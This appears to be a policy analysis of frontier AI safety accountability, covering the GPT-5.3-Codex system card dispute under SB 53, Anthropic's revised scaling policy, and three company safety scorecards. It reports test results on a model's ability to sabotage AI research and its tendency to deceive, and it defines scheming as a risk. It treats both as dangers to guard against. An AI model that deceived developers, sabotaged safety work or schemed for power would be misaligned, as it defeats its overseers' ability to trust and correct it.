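OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published a detailed system card the same day. Critics, who had complained that GPT-4.1 had no report, used this one as evidence that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at this level could, for example, automate a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach that level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached it, but chose to be cautious because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and OpenAI couldn't rule it out.

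The High rating triggered safeguards against misuse by customers, such as monitoring and identity checks. The dispute concerns separate safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required these for any model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The group alleged that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

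OpenAI had already addressed this near the end of the card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed these safeguards when used inside the company. It said it had meant to require them only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

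Whether OpenAI broke its commitment depends on this reading of the framework, because OpenAI more or less concedes that it didn't have the extra safeguards. It had been monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it says in the card that such monitoring can't prevent harm in the way a full safeguards report would require.

Critics think OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project adds that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

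Even on OpenAI's reading, there is a problem with the evidence about autonomy. The company admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that those tests showed no such ability and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But other findings in the card point the other way:

- OpenAI itself writes that the model's hacking results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".
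- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It rated the model's tendency to deceive on its own initiative as low, though not zero.

None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous inside OpenAI, and the model failed every challenge in the security company Irregular's separate test of planning and carrying out long cyberattacks. But OpenAI applied two different standards of proof. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule out that ability, then treated a lack of evidence for autonomy as enough to conclude that the model lacked it, despite having no reliable test. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking,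 the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the framework.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies, which can write whatever plan they like and change it when necessary, as long as they follow it and are honest about it. That seems right, and the timing is hard to excuse because OpenAI could have amended one sentence of the framework before the launch.

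Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalty. In February 2026 the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Without the card, The Midas Project would have had much less evidence. The card served its purpose, because OpenAI used it to disclose the High rating, the gap in its monitoring and the disputed reading. But these disclosures also exposed OpenAI to an accusation that a vaguer report would have avoided, and a company's lawyers could easily conclude that it is safer to publish less.

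### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic, which had the Seoul Tracker's best grade, changed its rules openly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

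Gallagher reports two explanations from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding a dangerous capability could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown while competitors carried on. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

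Calling this simply a broken promise gives Karnofsky's argument too little credit. A rule is badly designed if it punishes a company for finding danger in its own tests, and OpenAI's dispute over autonomy shows how much can depend on one such finding. Kaplan's reason is weaker as a defence of the original promise. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the commitment, and a promise to pause is worth little unless it holds when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. Google had at least warned in its framework that it might not act alone.

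The Midas Project also objected to the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On Gallagher's account, California can enforce few of Anthropic's promises, because the detailed ones are in the voluntary policy. This is more awkward because Anthropic had supported SB 53, though the law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain.

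For that reason Gallagher doubts that outside audits would be enough. In Gallagher's view, an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. Gallagher would rather have an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. Dean Ball, another participant in the debate, has said that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't want the companies to write them either.

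## Three scorecards that grade whole companies: AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index

While the Midas Project covers broken promises one at a time, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute give each company an overall grade, so readers can quickly compare OpenAI with Google. All three rank Anthropic first, but none gives it a good mark. They assess different things, and readers can learn little from the grades about whether a company publishes its system cards on time.

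### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He listed actions that would make frontier AI safer, then used public information to score each company on how far it had taken them.

Some readers soon objected that Stein-Perlman was penalising companies for releasing their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter a model. He gave credit for controls such as checking customers' identities, but a company can't impose these once anyone can download the model, and they may not be worthwhile for a model that poses little risk. He agreed that this was a flaw but didn't think fixing it would change any company's score.

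A commenter from the Center for AI Safety complained that the criteria focused on AI escaping human control and neglected biological weapons. The commenter also thought the security scores seemed reversed, because the big technology companies have protected valuable data for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google was ahead on security, but said it was hard to find objective criteria that would show this using only public information.

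He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven weighted categories, with these scores for the top three companies in July of that year:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
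| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta got 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

The category weights hardly affect the order at the top. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Stein-Perlman's choice of which actions to grade matters much more. For example, he wants companies to prepare for "scheming" before models can do serious damage. An AI schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while working to gain power. He also wants companies to be ready to protect their models from the world's best hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Both actions prepare for future risks, so a company can score close to zero on them without having put anyone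 in danger yet.

Stein-Perlman called his scores "largely judgment calls" and endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers. When a reader in the discussion under his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) asked why the site then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 37% would mean. Such a score doesn't mean much by itself, since 100% would only be full marks on one person's list. The scores are more useful for comparing companies and for finding the parts of the site worth reading.

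Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). His scores therefore don't cover anything the companies did in 2026, including Anthropic's rewritten policy.

### SaferAI

SaferAI first rated companies in October 2024, using all their public documents, including system cards. For its second round, in July 2025, it looked only at the text of their safety frameworks. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in the first round, but the change of method may explain part of that. Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google had done some good safety research but scored low because it made few solid commitments in its policies.

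SaferAI grades each company's framework on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). SaferAI's researchers set out the full method in a later paper on twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework earns fewer points for saying "we may consider" than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it. The team published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a company that disagrees with a score can look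 up why it lost points.

Anthropic came first again with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors. They find this encouraging, because a typical company could almost triple its score using only commitments that some competitor has already made. But the standard is also demanding, since the best parts of all twelve documents combined would earn only about half the marks. The researchers call their benchmark "aspirational" and note that the older industries had decades to develop such practices.

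The gap is widest in governance, where copying would give a company 75% but the median score is 20%. Companies could fix much of this quickly, because other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, copying would give a company 28%, which OpenAI already scores. One criterion there is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, and every company scores below 25% on it.

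G42's framework came third with 24%, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write it. The ranking doesn't necessarily mean that the graders were biased, because people who know the criteria will naturally write a document that meets them. But it shows that a company can raise its score by writing a better document, whatever it does in practice.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite Grok 4's missing card, since xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI's method has no way of marking xAI down for that, or Google for its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers left out system cards for three reasons:

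- a card records what a company did once, while a framework is a standing commitment
- large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them
- cards vary in detail even within one company, which makes consistent scoring difficult

These are decent reasons, but they mean a company could stop publishing system cards and still keep its score. Mistral AI has no framework and isn't on the list, so it avoids a low mark.

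SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, he expected a more credible organisation to soon produce something simpler, scored by recognised experts. The Future of Life Institute did so within months with its AI Safety Index. It dates the first edition to November 2024, when seven experts assessed six companies. It published further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, adding one company each time.

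The Future of Life Institute uses American school grades, in which a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. The top score has barely moved since the second edition. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), 2.67 in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that December, and 2.66 in July 2026, a C+ each time. The companies behind it have caught up a little, with OpenAI going from 2.10 to 2.31 and then 2.28, and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.08 and then 2.01.

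For the 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) answered it, but xAI, for the first time, did not. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies in each domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

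Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None got above a D+ in that domain.

Anthropic's overall score is higher than its published domain grades imply. Its six grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. These average 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The institute doesn't explain the difference, though rounding the domain grades down would account for it. If the reviewers' average for a domain was 2.9, for example, the institute would print a B- (2.7) and still use 2.9 to calculate the overall score. The other companies' results fit this explanation, since all nine have a higher overall score than their letter grades imply.

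If the institute does round down, some changes of grade mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026 because its score slipped by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's text still lists it as a C+ in one place. xAI got an F with 0.65, when 0.70 would have been a D-, but its score had fallen much further, from 1.23 a year earlier.

The reviewers' comments are harsher than the grades suggest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic kept the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Better work in other areas may have made up for the retreat,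 but outsiders can't tell because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

### What the grades can't settle

None of the 37 indicators, as the institute defines them, measures whether a company published a system card for each new model, or did so on time. The indicator on the Seoul commitments is about developing safety frameworks. The closest match is in the risk assessment domain, where reviewers judge the dangerous-capability evaluations of each company's current flagship model. System cards are part of the evidence, so a reviewer may well mark a company down if one is missing. But a year later, a card published six weeks late looks much the same as one published on launch day, and the domain would not cover a secondary model such as GPT-4.1. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the scores do not certify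 how safely individual models perform.

It is tempting to treat the scorecards as three independent opinions, especially since all three put Anthropic first. Their results for five companies were as follows:

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 35% | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
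| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 5% | 22% | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 3% | 18% | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |

But the institute borrows from the other two. SaferAI supplied its indicators for safety frameworks and the underlying evidence, and its list of safety research comes from AI Lab Watch, with newer work and more companies added. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, so they can still disagree with SaferAI, but a mistake in the shared evidence could affect both results. All three graders also depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic publishes a lot. Their agreement is decent evidence that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors, and weaker evidence that it is safer.

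SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while Stein-Perlman and the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas Google relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two graders also counted work such as safety research, where Google is much stronger, so the ranking depends on whether a grader gives more weight to a company's promises or its actions.

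The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies on what companies disclose. It says it must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a "significant limitation", and accepts that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. It therefore chooses indicators for which meaningful evidence exists, and so doesn't try to grade spending on cybersecurity. Its survey also helps by giving companies a way to share more, as Meta and Google DeepMind did with details of their whistleblowing policies, but outsiders can't check the answers any more easily than they can check a system card.

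Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing fitted in with its own use of a model, and it admitted that the testers had finished only after "broad internal use". The institute then told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use earlier. This is good advice, but companies that said nothing avoided the criticism. The reviewers still gave OpenAI the top result for risk assessment.

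Chinese companies pose a different problem because they are subject to binding rules on security assessments and filings with regulators, and make fewer voluntary promises. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they don't mistake a different system for inaction, but it doesn't tell them how much credit to give companies for complying with that law.

Reviewers also decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, and not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute argues that this lets experts stress what they consider most critical, and it gives reviewers grading scales with absolute standards to keep results comparable. It concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency. Small score changes between editions therefore deserve little attention. In 2026 the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use,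 and either change could easily move a score by a few hundredths.

The institute campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. When it released the 2026 edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both count towards "information sharing", but endorsing the statement is an odd fit for that category because a company could share everything it knows about its models and still oppose a ban.

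The institute replies that independent experts do the grading, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they saw. This is a reasonable safeguard against staff adjusting the scores, but the institute still picks the reviewers and the questions. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Most people would call that a conflict of interest, or close to one, though it doesn't make her grades unfair.

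Campaigning brings the Index publicity that a one-person website struggles to get. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the December 2025 edition for a business audience, under a headline that named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having "some of the worst grades possible". If companies respond mainly to bad publicity, the institute's grades may influence them more than SaferAI's 100,000 words of reasons, even though SaferAI's work is much easier to check.
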